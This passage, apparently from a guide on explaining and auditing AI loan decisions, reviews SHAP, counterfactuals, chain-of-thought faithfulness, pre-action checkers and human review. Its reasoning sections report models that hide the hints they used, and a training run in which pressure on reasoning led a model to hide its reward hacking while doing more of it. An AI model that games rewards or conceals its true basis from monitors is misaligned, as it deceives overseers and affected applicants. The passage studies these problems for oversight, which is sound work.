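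Rudin's first main argument is that a separate explanation of a complicated model must be wrong in some cases, because an explanation that always matched the model would be equivalent to it and could replace it. If a simple substitute agrees with the original in 90% of cases, it misdescribes the other 10%, and applicants can't tell which group they are in. Rudin's second is that complicated models are often no more accurate than simple ones when the data are a table of meaningful facts. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts have used to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, draws on more than a hundred factors. Rudin reports that three rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as well.

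One objection is that the claim about accuracy concerns tables, and no scorecard can process a set of accounts or a letter from an applicant. The philosopher Alex John London argued in the same year that doctors rightly use treatments whose mechanism nobody understands if trials show that they work, so insisting on readable models could deny patients a more accurate system. In *It's Just Not That Simple*, Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues (2022) questioned whether readable models are easier to understand. They tested how well people could anticipate a model's output and identify its most important input, and found that people could do as well with complicated models as with supposedly readable ones.

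London's argument suits decisions that people judge by their average results. It is weaker for credit, where an applicant may be entitled to the reasons for a particular refusal. The objection about text is correct, but it applies to only part of the loan agent's work. The bank may need a language model to extract the cash flow from the accounts, but ordinary software can divide two numbers and compare the result with 1.10 and 1.25. If the bank split the work this way, the threshold would be in one line of code that anyone could compare with the policy in force. The software would still refuse the loan if that line contained the version 6 rule, but the mistake would be much easier to find and correct.

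### Dividing a score among its inputs

Feature attribution leaves the model as it is and divides its score among the inputs. The best-known method, SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee published in 2017, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. The contribution of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*!] × [*v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*)]

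where *n* is the number of inputs, the sum covers every set *S* of the other inputs, and *v* is the model's score when it has only the inputs in that set. In other words, the method adds the inputs one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that each one causes.

Suppose a conventional credit model uses two facts to score an applicant's chance of repaying: a recent missed payment (A) and a short credit history (B). The score is 0.50 with neither, 0.30 with A alone, 0.45 with B alone and 0.10 with both.

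| Order | Change from A | Change from B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 0.30 − 0.50 = −0.20 | 0.10 − 0.30 = −0.20 |
| B first, then A | 0.10 − 0.45 = −0.35 | 0.45 − 0.50 = −0.05 |
| Average | −0.275 | −0.125 |

The two contributions add up to −0.40, the full drop from 0.50 to 0.10. The method is attractive for reports because it accounts for the whole score. The missed payment is the main reason for the drop, so a lender could name it first in a refusal notice.

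The contributions don't predict what would happen if a fact changed. Suppose the bank approves scores of 0.40 or more. Adding the missed payment's 0.275 to the applicant's score of 0.10 gives 0.375, which suggests that the applicant would fail even without the missed payment. But the model's score with B alone is 0.45, so the applicant would pass. Together, the two facts lower the score by 0.15 more than the sum of their separate effects, and the Shapley formula splits this extra reduction equally between them.

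Most models cannot score an applicant without a particular fact, so the software replaces that fact with values from a comparison group of other people. A different group gives different contributions. Exact calculation also quickly becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows, because 30 inputs have more than a billion possible sets. Faster exact methods exist for some kinds of model, and for others the software estimates the contributions.

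An older method, LIME, runs the model on randomly altered copies of the case and fits a simple formula to the outputs. Pathak (2026) points out in *TRACE* that this randomness can produce different explanations of the same prediction from one run to the next, which is hard to defend to someone who asks why a bank refused a loan. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) found a more serious weakness. They built models that discriminated on real data but not on the artificial inputs these methods generate, and the explanations pointed to harmless features. An auditor who suspects discrimination should therefore also test the model on realistic cases.

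Attribution works well for a score based on a few dozen facts. It is less useful for the lending agent, which reads thousands of tokens over several steps, because an underwriter would learn very little from a table that gave every word of the lending policy a small number.

### Giving the applicant a change that would have mattered

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2018), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people the smallest change that would have led to a different result. The loan refusal has at least two such explanations. Cover would have reached 1.25 with the extra 7,000 in yearly cash flow, or with yearly debt service of 94,400. Both are true of the rule the agent applied, but the second is more useful to someone who could ask for a smaller loan or a longer term. The bank decides which one to mention, so it should have a written rule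 for choosing.

A counterfactual reveals little about how the model works, which Pathak counts as a limitation in audits. But anyone with access to the model can check the counterfactual by making the change it describes and rerunning the case.

### Written reasoning and internal signals

Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. These steps are usually the easiest explanation of an agent's output to get. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites findings that the reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, as in a long calculation where the text serves as scratch paper. It also cites work in which models kept writing long after they had settled on an answer. The loan decision requires one division and one comparison, which a large model can probably do without writing them out, so the steps it writes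 may be less reliable as an explanation.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) concludes that a model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, is neither necessary nor sufficient for interpretability. It found that about 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought relied on them as an interpretability technique, in ways that would fail if the reasoning did not reflect what the model did. It recommends that people keep using written reasoning to communicate and to monitor models, but that anyone who offers it as an explanation test its faithfulness and report the result.

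Researchers can also examine the model's internal calculations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal route estimated the sum while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had got 95, its reply described the method taught in school, adding the ones and carrying the 1. The answer was right and the explanation was clear, but the model had not used that method.

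A simpler technique is a probe, a small classifier that learns to detect something from a model's internal numbers. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes to predict whether a model would use a planted hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes did as well as another language model that read the finished reasoning. In *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026), Wang, He and colleagues trained a classifier on features from successive layers of a model to find where its reasoning becomes unfaithful.

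These techniques work best when the researcher already knows what to look for. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) judges explanations by whether they hold up in experiments. It found that interpretability tools did not improve explanations of a small open model, Qwen3-8B, even with the model's written reasoning switched on. The bank cannot use these tools on a hosted model because they require access to the model's internal numbers.

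### How to test an explanation

An explanation can be unfaithful by naming a factor that played no part in the output or by leaving out one that did. To detect the first fault, the tester changes a factor the explanation names and checks whether the output changes; to detect the second, the tester does the same with a factor the explanation does not mention, such as the postcode.

An explanation can be true even if correcting the factor it names leaves the output unchanged. For example, if an applicant fails two rules and the explanation mentions only the first, the refusal will stand until the tester corrects both. The tester also has to allow for ordinary variation between runs, as with reworded inputs.

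For written reasoning, the tester can edit the steps and let the model continue from the altered text. *Fragile Thoughts* (Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) did this with 13 models and five kinds of alteration to mathematical reasoning. Small models lost 50% to 60% of their accuracy after an arithmetic error was inserted, while superfluous steps caused a loss of 0% to 6%. The small models' answers therefore depended heavily on the written arithmetic. Larger models lost less after an arithmetic error, but they may have either corrected the mistake or made little use of the text.

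Another approach is to plant a cause. The tester asks a multiple-choice question, asks it again with a hint that points to one of the answers, and keeps the cases in which the model switches to that answer. Then

acknowledgement rate = switched cases in which the reasoning mentions using the hint / all switched cases

If 30 out of 100 answers switch and the hint appears in the reasoning for 9 of those 30, the rate is 9 out of 30, or 30%. Some of the 30 might have switched by chance, so a careful tester also repeats the questions without a hint and corrects for this.

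### What models leave out of their reasoning

Turpin, Michael and colleagues showed in 2023 that models could follow a cue in the prompt and then justify the answer without mentioning the cue. In January 2025, *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* found that models that learn to reason at length before answering mentioned cues significantly more often than other models did.

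Reasoning models still often failed to mention the hints they used. Later in 2025, Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen, Benton and colleagues, used six kinds of hint, including a remark attributed to a Stanford professor and an answer hidden in the question's metadata. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. Unfaithful reasoning was longer on average than faithful reasoning, so reviewers should not treat length as a sign of faithfulness.

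In March 2026, *Lie to Me* repeated this kind of test and compared the reasoning with the final answer. It gives Anthropic's result as 39% for both models. A keyword search found an acknowledgement of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. The difference varied by model, with figures of 99.3% and 79.9% for Qwen3.5-27B and 95.5% and 72.5% for DeepSeek R1. Keyword counts are rough, because a text can contain a keyword without acknowledging any influence. Even so, a bank that saves only the final answer probably loses much of the evidence, so it should also log the reasoning where its contract with the provider allows.

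Hint tests examine one cue that the tester chose in advance. *Would this change your answer?* describes evidence of unfaithful reasoning without planted cues. In one example, from Arcuschin and colleagues, a model could answer "yes" both to whether X is greater than Y and to whether Y is greater than X, so at least one of the two chains of reasoning had to be wrong. The paper's own experiments also found reasoning that contained no false statement but left out an important part of the decision.

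*Do models say what they learn?* is the experiment closest to the bank's problem. It trained a chat model with 7 billion weights on loan approvals with a simple bias, such as approving every Canadian applicant. The model learned to decide entirely by attributes such as nationality or gender, but its reasoning rarely mentioned them. Because the researchers planted the bias, the experiment does not estimate how common such bias is, but it does mean that a bank cannot rule out discrimination by searching its agent's reasoning for the word "nationality".

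Reasoning can also reassure a reader while openly describing a departure from the task. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) uses "faithfulness" differently, to mean keeping to the source and the task. On one set of sources, 65.1% of a Claude Sonnet model's reasoning texts argued that the source was misinformation, and the model then departed from it. Someone who read only the reasoning would see a responsible safety judgement. They would need the original instruction to notice that the model had replaced the task with another, so the bank should show reviewers the prompt next to the reasoning.

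### Training pressure can remove the evidence and leave the behaviour

In October 2026, Google reported what happened to a model's reward hacking (getting a good grade without doing the task properly) in a training run where the model's written reasoning could itself affect its grade (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*; Google, 2026, *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report*). *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the passage with the details.

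During training, hacking-related wording in the model's reasoning, used to measure open discussion of shortcuts, fell by 61%. But solution features associated with shortcuts became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the training process, this wording stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the change. Google used a small run that was not part of any production model, so the percentages may not carry over to the models banks use.

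Counting words can be misleading. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them silently, and the total rose by 26%, in line with the features of the solutions. At the end it would have taken 126 shortcuts, about 46 of them silently. Silent shortcuts would have roughly quadrupled, while someone counting hacking-related words would have reported a 61% fall.

OpenAI had found the same danger in 2025. According to *CoT Monitoring*, a moderate penalty based on agents' reasoning could make them both more capable and better behaved, but under too much pressure they learned to hide their intent and kept cheating. The paper suggests that developers may have to forgo some of that improvement to keep the reasoning informative. Less direct pressures can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought*, a length penalty led a model tracking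 coin flips to use abbreviations that readers could no longer interpret with certainty.

Reading a model's reasoning is still a good way to catch misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) states that it can be far more effective than watching only the model's actions and outputs. A monitor that catches many problems is worth having even if it misses some, but an explanation of one refusal has to be true of that refusal, which is a harder standard. The advantage of monitoring the reasoning may also be shrinking. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a commentary on OpenAI's Astra model, reports that Astra can do much more without written reasoning than its predecessor could and has much more control over what it writes. It quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that "our ability to rely on CoT monitoring is progressively diminishing".

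The bank should ask its provider whether the model's training rewarded or penalized its written reasoning. The bank should also avoid prompts that tell the model what to leave out of that reasoning. An instruction never to mention an applicant's nationality would keep it out of the written reasoning without preventing it from affecting the decision.

### A faithful explanation of the wrong refusal

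The loan agent's explanation is that cover of 1.18 is below the required 1.25. To test this, the bank gives the agent the passage from version 6 that the agent retrieved in January, so that a different search result cannot affect the test. The bank then changes one thing at a time and runs each altered case 20 times. The results here are invented.

| Change | What should happen if the explanation is faithful | Result |
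|---|---|---|
| Cash flow rises to 126,000, so cover is 1.26 | The agent stops refusing | No refusals in 20 runs |
| Cash flow and debt service both double, so cover stays at 1.18 | The agent still refuses | 20 refusals |
| The passage gives 1.15 instead of 1.25 | The agent stops refusing | No refusals in 20 runs |
| The applicant has a different postcode | The agent still refuses | 20 refusals |

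The second row distinguishes an agent that uses the ratio from one that merely prefers large cash flows. The third confirms that the agent takes the threshold from the document and not from its training. The fourth is the weakest, because it covers only one other postcode and its 20 unchanged refusals rule out, with 95% confidence, only a postcode effect that appears in more than 14% of runs.

The refusal was wrong, even though the explanation is short, can be followed by any applicant, and passes every test. Neither the explanation nor the tests contain any sign of version 7. More detailed tests of the same kind would only give stronger evidence that the agent applied the 1.25 rule.

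If the bank's software looked up the policy in the register and attached its dates, the explanation would read "refused under lending policy version 6, in force until 31 December". Anyone who compared that with a decision dated 10 January could see that the policy had already expired.

### Whether explanations stay stable over time

A bank that explains refusals with feature attribution also needs to know whether similar applicants get similar reasons from month to month. Pathak's *TRACE*, which appeared in October 2026, proposes to monitor this. It gives each explanation a quality score

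*Q* = 0.5 × confidence + 0.3 × agreement + 0.2 × stability

Confidence depends on how much of the variation in predictions the eight most important inputs account for. Agreement measures how similarly SHAP and LIME rank the inputs. Stability measures how similar SHAP contributions are for comparable decisions in successive weeks. A decision counts towards "explainability debt" if no available explanation scores at least 0.75.

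None of these components tests whether an explanation is faithful. SHAP and LIME can both attribute a model's output to the same harmless feature, as they did for the models Slack and colleagues built, and a false explanation can stay the same for years.

The stability measure can also miss an important change. It uses cosine similarity, which compares the direction of two lists of numbers and ignores their size. In the Shapley example, the contributions were −0.275 for the missed payment and −0.125 for the short history. If the two figures swapped places the next week, the main reason for refusal would have changed, and a US lender might have to give a different one. The similarity would still be

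2 × (0.275 × 0.125) / (0.275² + 0.125²) = 0.75

Because stability has a weight of only 0.2, the swap would lower the quality score by about 0.05.

Pathak's evidence is a single fraud-detection system that handled 50,000 transactions a day for a year. Its accuracy stayed at 98.46% while the reported share of poorly explained decisions rose from 11% to 23%. Pathak concludes that a breach of the 25% limit was predictable six months ahead, but the figures do not fit together:

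- The share rose by about 0.24 percentage points a week, not the 0.8 points that the forecast uses.
- The 23% on the day of the audit is below the limit that the system is supposed to have breached.
- Transactions above $10,000 made up 12% of the volume, and 62% of them were poorly explained. That contributes about 7 percentage points to the total, not the reported 18.

The paper also states that Article 13 of the AI Act has required explanations of individual decisions since August 2026. Both the date and the duty are wrong. Pathak has applied for a patent on parts of the framework, and no other organisation has tested it.

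The proposal's ideas of checking explanations on a regular sample and reporting risky categories separately are still sensible, and a bank can adopt them without the formula. It could keep a fixed set of old applications, recalculate their explanations after every model update, and list the cases where the main reason changed. Repeating the calculation on an unchanged model would show how many of those changes come from the explanation method itself.

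### Do explanations help reviewers catch errors?

The bank's underwriters are supposed to notice when the agent is wrong, but experiments have often found that explanations don't reliably help people do this. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues, 2021), people estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. Those who could see how a simple model worked were better at predicting its output but less able to correct it when it made a large mistake, apparently because the extra information distracted them from the apartment's unusual features.

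*Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested 457 hospital clinicians on written patient cases. Their accuracy was 73% without AI. It fell by 11.3 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased model, and by 9.1 points when they also saw image explanations showing that the model focused on irrelevant features. The difference between these two drops was small enough to be due to chance.

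Explanations work better when they make errors easy to check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, had people solve mazes with an AI system that sometimes gave wrong answers. Explanations reduced overreliance when the maze was hard and the explanation made checking the answer easier than solving the maze alone. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, found that people also relied less on wrong advice if the interface made them think first, for example by asking for their own answer before showing the system's. People liked these designs less than ordinary explanations.

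These studies used older systems, and few participants did the task for a living under a bank's time pressure, but the findings plausibly apply to the loan. An underwriter can confirm in a second that 1.18 is below 1.25 and will probably approve the refusal, because nothing in the explanation prompts a search for version 7. If the screen showed the current policy next to the one the agent used, noticing the error would be about as easy as confirming the arithmetic.

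The bank can measure how the explanation affects its own staff by planting errors in test files and showing the explanation to only half of the reviewers. The test has to be reasonably large. Suppose reviewers with explanations catch 24 of 40 planted errors and those without catch 18 of 40. The difference is 15 percentage points, but its 95% confidence interval runs from about −7 to 37, so the explanations could have made the reviewers slightly worse. The bank should also include correct decisions and count how often reviewers reject them, because an explanation that makes people suspicious of everything would raise the number of errors they catch too.

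## Judge whether the output was appropriate

The agent's explanation passed every test, but the refusal was wrong under version 7 of the lending policy. To judge an output, a reviewer needs a standard from outside the system, which can be a rule in force, an expert's judgement, a later outcome or a permitted purpose.

A rule as exact as version 7 is easy to apply, but it can still be faulty. If one of its thresholds broke discrimination law, a decision that followed it would still be inappropriate.

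Expert judgement is necessary where the rule does not determine the decision. Version 7 sends an applicant with a cover ratio of 1.18 to an underwriter but does not specify what the underwriter should decide.

The outcome needed to judge a decision is often unknown. If the bank refuses a loan, it never finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it. A single outcome is also weak evidence of whether a decision was appropriate, because some loans with only a 5% chance of default will default. Outcomes are more useful for judging groups of decisions. If the bank estimates a 5% chance of default for each of 100 loans and 15 default, its estimates are probably too optimistic.

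A permitted purpose limits what the system may do. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an assistant meant only to answer questions about configuring a clinical research platform. If a user asks for treatment advice, the assistant should decline or redirect the question, and an answer counts as a failure even if it is medically correct. The lending agent would fail in the same way if it added sound tax advice to a refusal letter.

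These standards can conflict. If the applicant's business fails next year, the refusal will have saved the bank money. But it was still inappropriate on 10 January, because the policy in force that day required a referral.

### Write the rule down before looking at the output

A reviewer who already knows that the agent refused the loan may look for reasons to accept the refusal. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published a consultation report on AI in June 2026. The FSB prefers firms to set performance thresholds before a system generates outputs, where possible, but acknowledges that this may be harder for agents.

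The bank can judge outputs in four steps:

1. Write down the rule, its source and the dates on which it applies.
2. List the evidence that the rule requires.
3. Apply the rule to each case without looking at the agent's answer, then compare the two.
4. Record the result as "right", "wrong", "not enough evidence" or "no answer obtained".

For longer written answers, Zhou recommends that experts list the facts a correct answer must contain, such as a numerical range, so that software can check for them. Zhou also advises organisations to decide in advance what each test result will trigger, for example a blocked release or an incident investigation.

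One of Khatchadourian's test cases shows why missing evidence needs its own category. A banking agent proposes to give a customer a tool for creating a referral link. The policy ends new referrals on 15 September 2025, and the customer says all the other conditions are met. The checker should allow the action if the clock shows 13 September and block it if the clock shows 17 September. If the clock returns "Current time unavailable", neither decision is justified, so the checker should request a review.

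"No answer obtained" covers crashes, timeouts and replies the software cannot use. In another of Khatchadourian's tests, software rejected three replies because the probabilities in them added up to 0.99 instead of 1. Counting these as wrong would treat a formatting problem as an error of judgement by the model. Leaving out failed runs can also distort the results. In a test on referral dates, one model ran out of space for its answer 22 times, and in 17 of those cases the date was missing, so leaving them out would have removed many of the hardest requests.

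Suppose the bank tests 100 applications and finds 80 right answers, 10 wrong ones, 6 cases without enough evidence and 4 without an answer. The agent was right in 89% of the cases the bank could judge. Across all 100, the true figure could be anywhere from 80% to 90%, so the bank should also report the unresolved cases.

### The loan refusal under version 7

To apply version 7, the reviewer needs the cash flow, the debt service, the date of the decision and the register of policy versions. Together, these show that the right output was a referral.

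Of the eight repeated runs, only the deviating one gave this answer, so agreement was 87.5% and accuracy was 12.5%.

Taking a majority vote would make the agent worse. If each run has a 1/8 chance of being right, the chance that at least two out of three runs are right is

3 × (1/8)² × (7/8) + (1/8)³ = 4.3%

Voting helps when the right answer is the most common one, which the bank cannot know without a standard.

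Small changes in the facts would lead to different verdicts on the refusal.

| What the reviewer finds | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Cover is 1.18 and the register shows that version 7 was in force | Wrong |
| Cover is 1.05 and the register shows that version 7 was in force | Right, although the agent used version 6 |
| Cover is 1.18 but the bank has overwritten the register | Not enough evidence |
| The agent timed out and the software substituted a refusal | No answer obtained from the agent, so the reviewer judges the bank's letter separately |

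Both versions require refusal when cover is below 1.10, so using the old policy made no difference to those applicants, including the one with cover of 1.05. The bank therefore needs to reopen refusals based on version 6 since 1 January only if cover was at least 1.10 and below 1.25.

### Consistent checkers can be consistently wrong

Experiments show the same gap between agreement and accuracy. In DFAH-Bench, Khatchadourian gave a small model, Granite 4.1 3B, a bookkeeping rule that required it to escalate differences of 1,000 cents or more. The model found a difference of 2,000 cents but chose to investigate instead of escalating. It made the same mistake in all three runs, so its agreement score was perfect.

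A larger test covered two models that check a banking agent's proposed actions. One writes out a decision, and the other, Jev, chooses from fixed options and returns a probability for each. Khatchadourian wrote 36 scenarios on topics such as proof of identity and expired offers. Each scenario had one version in which the rules permitted the action, one in which they forbade it and one in which necessary evidence was missing. Each checker judged all 108 cases three times. Their input included the policy but not the correct labels.

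| Result | Written decision | Fixed choice |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of runs that matched the commonest verdict | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| Verdicts that matched the rule | 82.6% | 54.5% |
| Cases with the same wrong verdict in all three runs | 9 | 46 |
| Permitted actions approved | 106 of 106 | 67 of 107 |
| Forbidden actions approved | 2 of 103 | 0 of 106 |
| Actions approved although evidence was missing | 6 of 107 | 36 of 108 |

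The fixed-choice checker gave more consistent answers but was much less accurate. A bank that counted only approvals of forbidden actions would have preferred it, because it approved none. But it blocked 40 permitted actions and asked for a review in only 2 of the 108 requests with missing evidence. It would still have been the less accurate checker however the runs without a usable verdict were counted.

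These percentages do not measure harm. If a checker blocks an action when it should have asked for a review, the verdict is wrong, but the action does not happen. The cases were artificial, and no independent expert checked the labels. The provider may have reused saved answers, which would make a checker look more consistent than it is.

A separate test suggests that a checker should not see the agent's reasons. After a referral offer expired, the fixed-choice checker approved 18 of 20 requests that included the agent's written rationale and 1 of 20 that did not. Both sets came from a single task, and removing the rationale also shortened the input, so the cause is uncertain. Still, it would be easy for the bank to have the person or model judging a refusal reach a verdict before reading the agent's explanation.

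### A perfect repeat score from approving everyone

An agent can also be consistent because it ignores the differences between cases. Han proves that agreement between repeated runs of one case can't reveal this. An agent that always finds the right answer and an agent that refuses everyone will each repeat the same answer every time they are given the same application. To tell them apart, a tester needs at least two cases with different right answers.

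Han gave 32 invented financial cases to a single agent and to a chain of ten agents, all running the same small model at temperature zero. Each system gave the same verdict every time it repeated a case, but the two systems agreed with each other on only 16 cases. If every case has one right answer, each of the 16 disagreements includes at least one wrong verdict. At least one system therefore made eight or more mistakes, an error rate of at least 25%, even though its verdicts never changed between runs.

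Han then used 32 real applications for home-equity credit lines. An earlier credit formula had denied 12 of them, referred 10 and approved 10. The table shows how two small Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion weights, handled the same applications over five runs each.

| System | Average share of runs that matched the commonest verdict | Commonest verdicts | Variety *D* |
|---|---|---|---|
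| 3 billion, one agent, temperature zero | 100% | 32 approvals | 0 |
| 3 billion, ten agents, temperature zero | 98.1% | 15 denials, 15 referrals, 2 approvals | 0.804 |
| 3 billion, ten agents, default temperature | 61.9% | 19 denials, 13 referrals | 0.615 |
| 3 billion, fifty agents, default temperature | 74.4% | 30 denials, 2 referrals | 0.213 |
| 8 billion, fifty agents, default temperature | 83.1% | 30 referrals, 2 denials | 0.213 |

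The single agent with the perfect score approved everyone, including the 12 applicants the formula had denied. The two fifty-agent systems were less consistent but also gave nearly every applicant the same answer. One mostly denied applications and the other mostly referred them, so the default answer seems to depend on the model.

The entropy measure *D*, which also exposed the loss of variety in Han's longer chains, reflects how hard it would be to guess a verdict without knowing anything about the applicant. For 30 denials and 2 referrals, with three possible verdicts,

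*D* = −(0.9375 ln 0.9375 + 0.0625 ln 0.0625) / ln 3 = 0.213

*D* is low because someone who always guessed "deny" would be right 30 times out of 32. The formula's mix of 12, 10 and 10 gives a *D* of 0.997, close to the maximum of 1.

A high *D* does not show that the verdicts are right. Randomly shuffling the formula's 32 verdicts among the applicants would still give a *D* of 0.997. The ten-agent system at temperature zero combined high agreement with varied answers, but it approved only 2 applicants, while the formula approved 10. The formula's verdicts are not necessarily right either, but the difference shows that this system was applying a different lending standard.

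Small models may be especially prone to this fault. On the invented cases, Claude Sonnet 5 started with a much higher *D* of 0.749, but a chain of forty agents still reduced it by 68%. Longer chains also gave the models more text, so the study cannot isolate the effect of passing reports from one agent to the next. The bank's own test should include applications from all three bands of version 7 and compare each verdict with the policy.

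### Checks before an action can stop good work

The bank could also check a decision before acting on it. Khatchadourian tested such checks in a simulated bank with 698 policy and product documents. The agent attempted 90 tasks three times under each of three set-ups. One used only basic checks, such as whether the request was in the right format. Another added the written-decision checker, and the third added the fixed-choice checker instead. If a checker blocked an action or asked for a review, the software withheld the action and let the agent make up to two more proposals. A third denial ended the task.

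| Set-up | Completed, out of 270 attempts | Outcome unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Basic checks only | 121 | 10 |
| With written-decision checker | 81 | 7 |
| With fixed-choice checker | 70 | 7 |

The ranking would stay the same however the unknown attempts had turned out. The checkers therefore came with a large loss of completed work, but much of that loss had nothing to do with their judgement. The software withheld any proposal whose supporting text exceeded a size limit, without asking the checker. With the written-decision checker, 71 attempts ended after three denials, and in 67 of those the checker had seen none of the proposals. With the fixed-choice checker, the same was true of 57 of the 108 attempts that ended this way.

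This also makes the share of valid replies, a common quality measure, misleading. At least 98% of each checker's replies were valid, but the agent got a valid verdict on only 70% of its proposed actions with one checker and 74% with the other.

The experiment does not show how many bad actions the checkers prevented, because nobody independently judged the actions they stopped. Some of the lost tasks may have involved actions the bank should not have allowed. Before relying on a similar check, the bank should have experts judge random samples of both stopped and approved actions.

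For the loan, ordinary software can apply the policy in force and compare the result with the agent's decision. This would have stopped all seven wrong refusals and let the referral through. It would not help with decisions that depend on judgement, such as what the underwriter should do after the referral.

### Human review works only under some conditions

The traditional safeguard for such decisions is a human in the loop, a person who approves each output before it takes effect. In 2026, several financial regulators questioned whether this was still practical. In the speech *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, warned that AI capabilities seemed to be advancing ever faster. Seers (2026) quotes Breeden as saying that relying on human approval for all agent actions is "unlikely to be realistic". In *Regulators question human-in-the-loop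 as AI governance tool*, Alexander (2026) reports that executives at the Bank and the FSB considered it more important to retain overall accountability.

Firms made a similar argument at roundtables in late 2025. According to a summary by the Bank of England (2026), several participants wanted risk management to put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Those firms would have to pay for the human reviewers, so they have a financial interest in whether review is required.

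The numbers support the regulators' doubts. The bank's AI systems produce 50,000 outputs a day. Reviewing each for two minutes would take 1,667 hours, or about 208 people working eight hours each. But two or three underwriters could review every loan refusal if there are 100 a day and each takes ten minutes.

Having enough reviewers does not ensure that they find the errors, as the experiment with hospital clinicians showed. The FSB also warns of overreliance and "rubber-stamping", where people consistently approve what an agent recommends.

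The FSB still supports human oversight, provided that people have the ability, authority and incentive to intervene. It suggests that a person approve every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim, and supervise routine enquiries more lightly. It also counts a customer's right to appeal a loan denial as a form of oversight. The Daily Record's *Bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies* (2026) reports that US supervisors continue to emphasise human oversight and kill switches, which let people halt a system.

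This defence is convincing for loan refusals because they have serious consequences and can usually wait a few hours. An underwriter can also use information the agent lacks, for example by remembering that the policy changed in January or by calling the applicant. But the bank has to organise the review to allow this, for example by having the underwriter decide before seeing the agent's answer.

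The bank should also record what the underwriter checked. Devin's *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* similarly asks firms to preserve the basis of a human review if they rely on it as verification.

The share of decisions that underwriters overturn shows little about how well they catch errors without a separate estimate of the agent's error rate. If experts review a sample of the agent's refusals and find that 10% are wrong, but underwriters overturn only 1% of refusals, the underwriters are missing at least nine out of ten errors. If only 1% of refusals are wrong, the same overturn rate could mean that they catch every error.

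### What to do when experts disagree

When nobody has a verified right answer to compare an output with, the FSB suggests using subject-matter experts as evaluators, preferably from several disciplines. The bank should have the experts judge the cases independently before discussing them, since otherwise a senior colleague's opinion could hide disagreement.

The bank then needs to know how much of the experts' agreement could be chance. Suppose two underwriters each refuse 70 out of 100 applications and refer the other 30, and they agree on 80. If they had decided at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of cases. A common measure, Cohen's kappa, corrects for this:

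κ = (0.80 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) = 0.52

The underwriters' agreement was only about halfway between chance and perfect, so neither one's answers alone would be a reliable standard for judging the agent.

The agent's score should come from the 80 settled cases. If it matches the underwriters on 76 of those, its accuracy is 95%. The bank should report the 20 disputed cases separately. If a disputed answer counted as right whenever it matched either expert, the agent would get all 20 right, because there are only two possible answers and the experts chose different ones. Its score would then be 96 out of 100 whatever it answered on those cases.

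The bank should also find out why the experts disagree. Suppose another applicant has a cash flow of 112,000, including a one-off grant of 5,000, and debt service of 100,000. If the grant counts, cover is 1.12 and version 7 requires a referral. If it does not, cover is 1.07 and the policy requires refusal. The underwriters have found a gap in the policy, and whoever is responsible for the policy should state in writing whether one-off grants count. Until then, the agent should refer such cases, and a reviewer should record past refusals as disputed, not as wrong.

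Some disagreements will remain because both answers are defensible. Claude Opus 5 departed from its usual verdict when it referred a credit application over a single late payment, but a cautious underwriter might well have done the same. The bank still has to choose one approach and apply it to everyone, or applicants with the same record will get different answers depending on which person or run handles their case.

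## Open the evidence to an independent auditor

When the bank judges its own refusals, the applicant has to trust people whose employer could lose money or reputation if they find a mistake. An audit gives the task to someone without that interest. To turn its records of the loan refusal into an audit, the bank needs:

- a stated criterion, here the lending policy in force on the day of the decision
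- sufficient evidence, meaning enough for a second auditor to reach the same finding from the same file
- access that lets the auditor, not the bank, choose what to look at
- an independent auditor, who neither gains nor loses by the result
- a published finding, or at least one that the applicant and the supervisor can read

The bank's internal auditors can start early, so developers can repair a fault before it harms anyone. But Verma and colleagues report that outsiders don't find internal audits credible, partly because organisations rarely share the results. External auditors are more objective, but if they arrive only after the system is in use, a fault such as the version 6 search can affect applicants for months.

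### What each level of access allows an auditor to conclude

| Access | What the auditor can do | What the auditor can conclude about the loan | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
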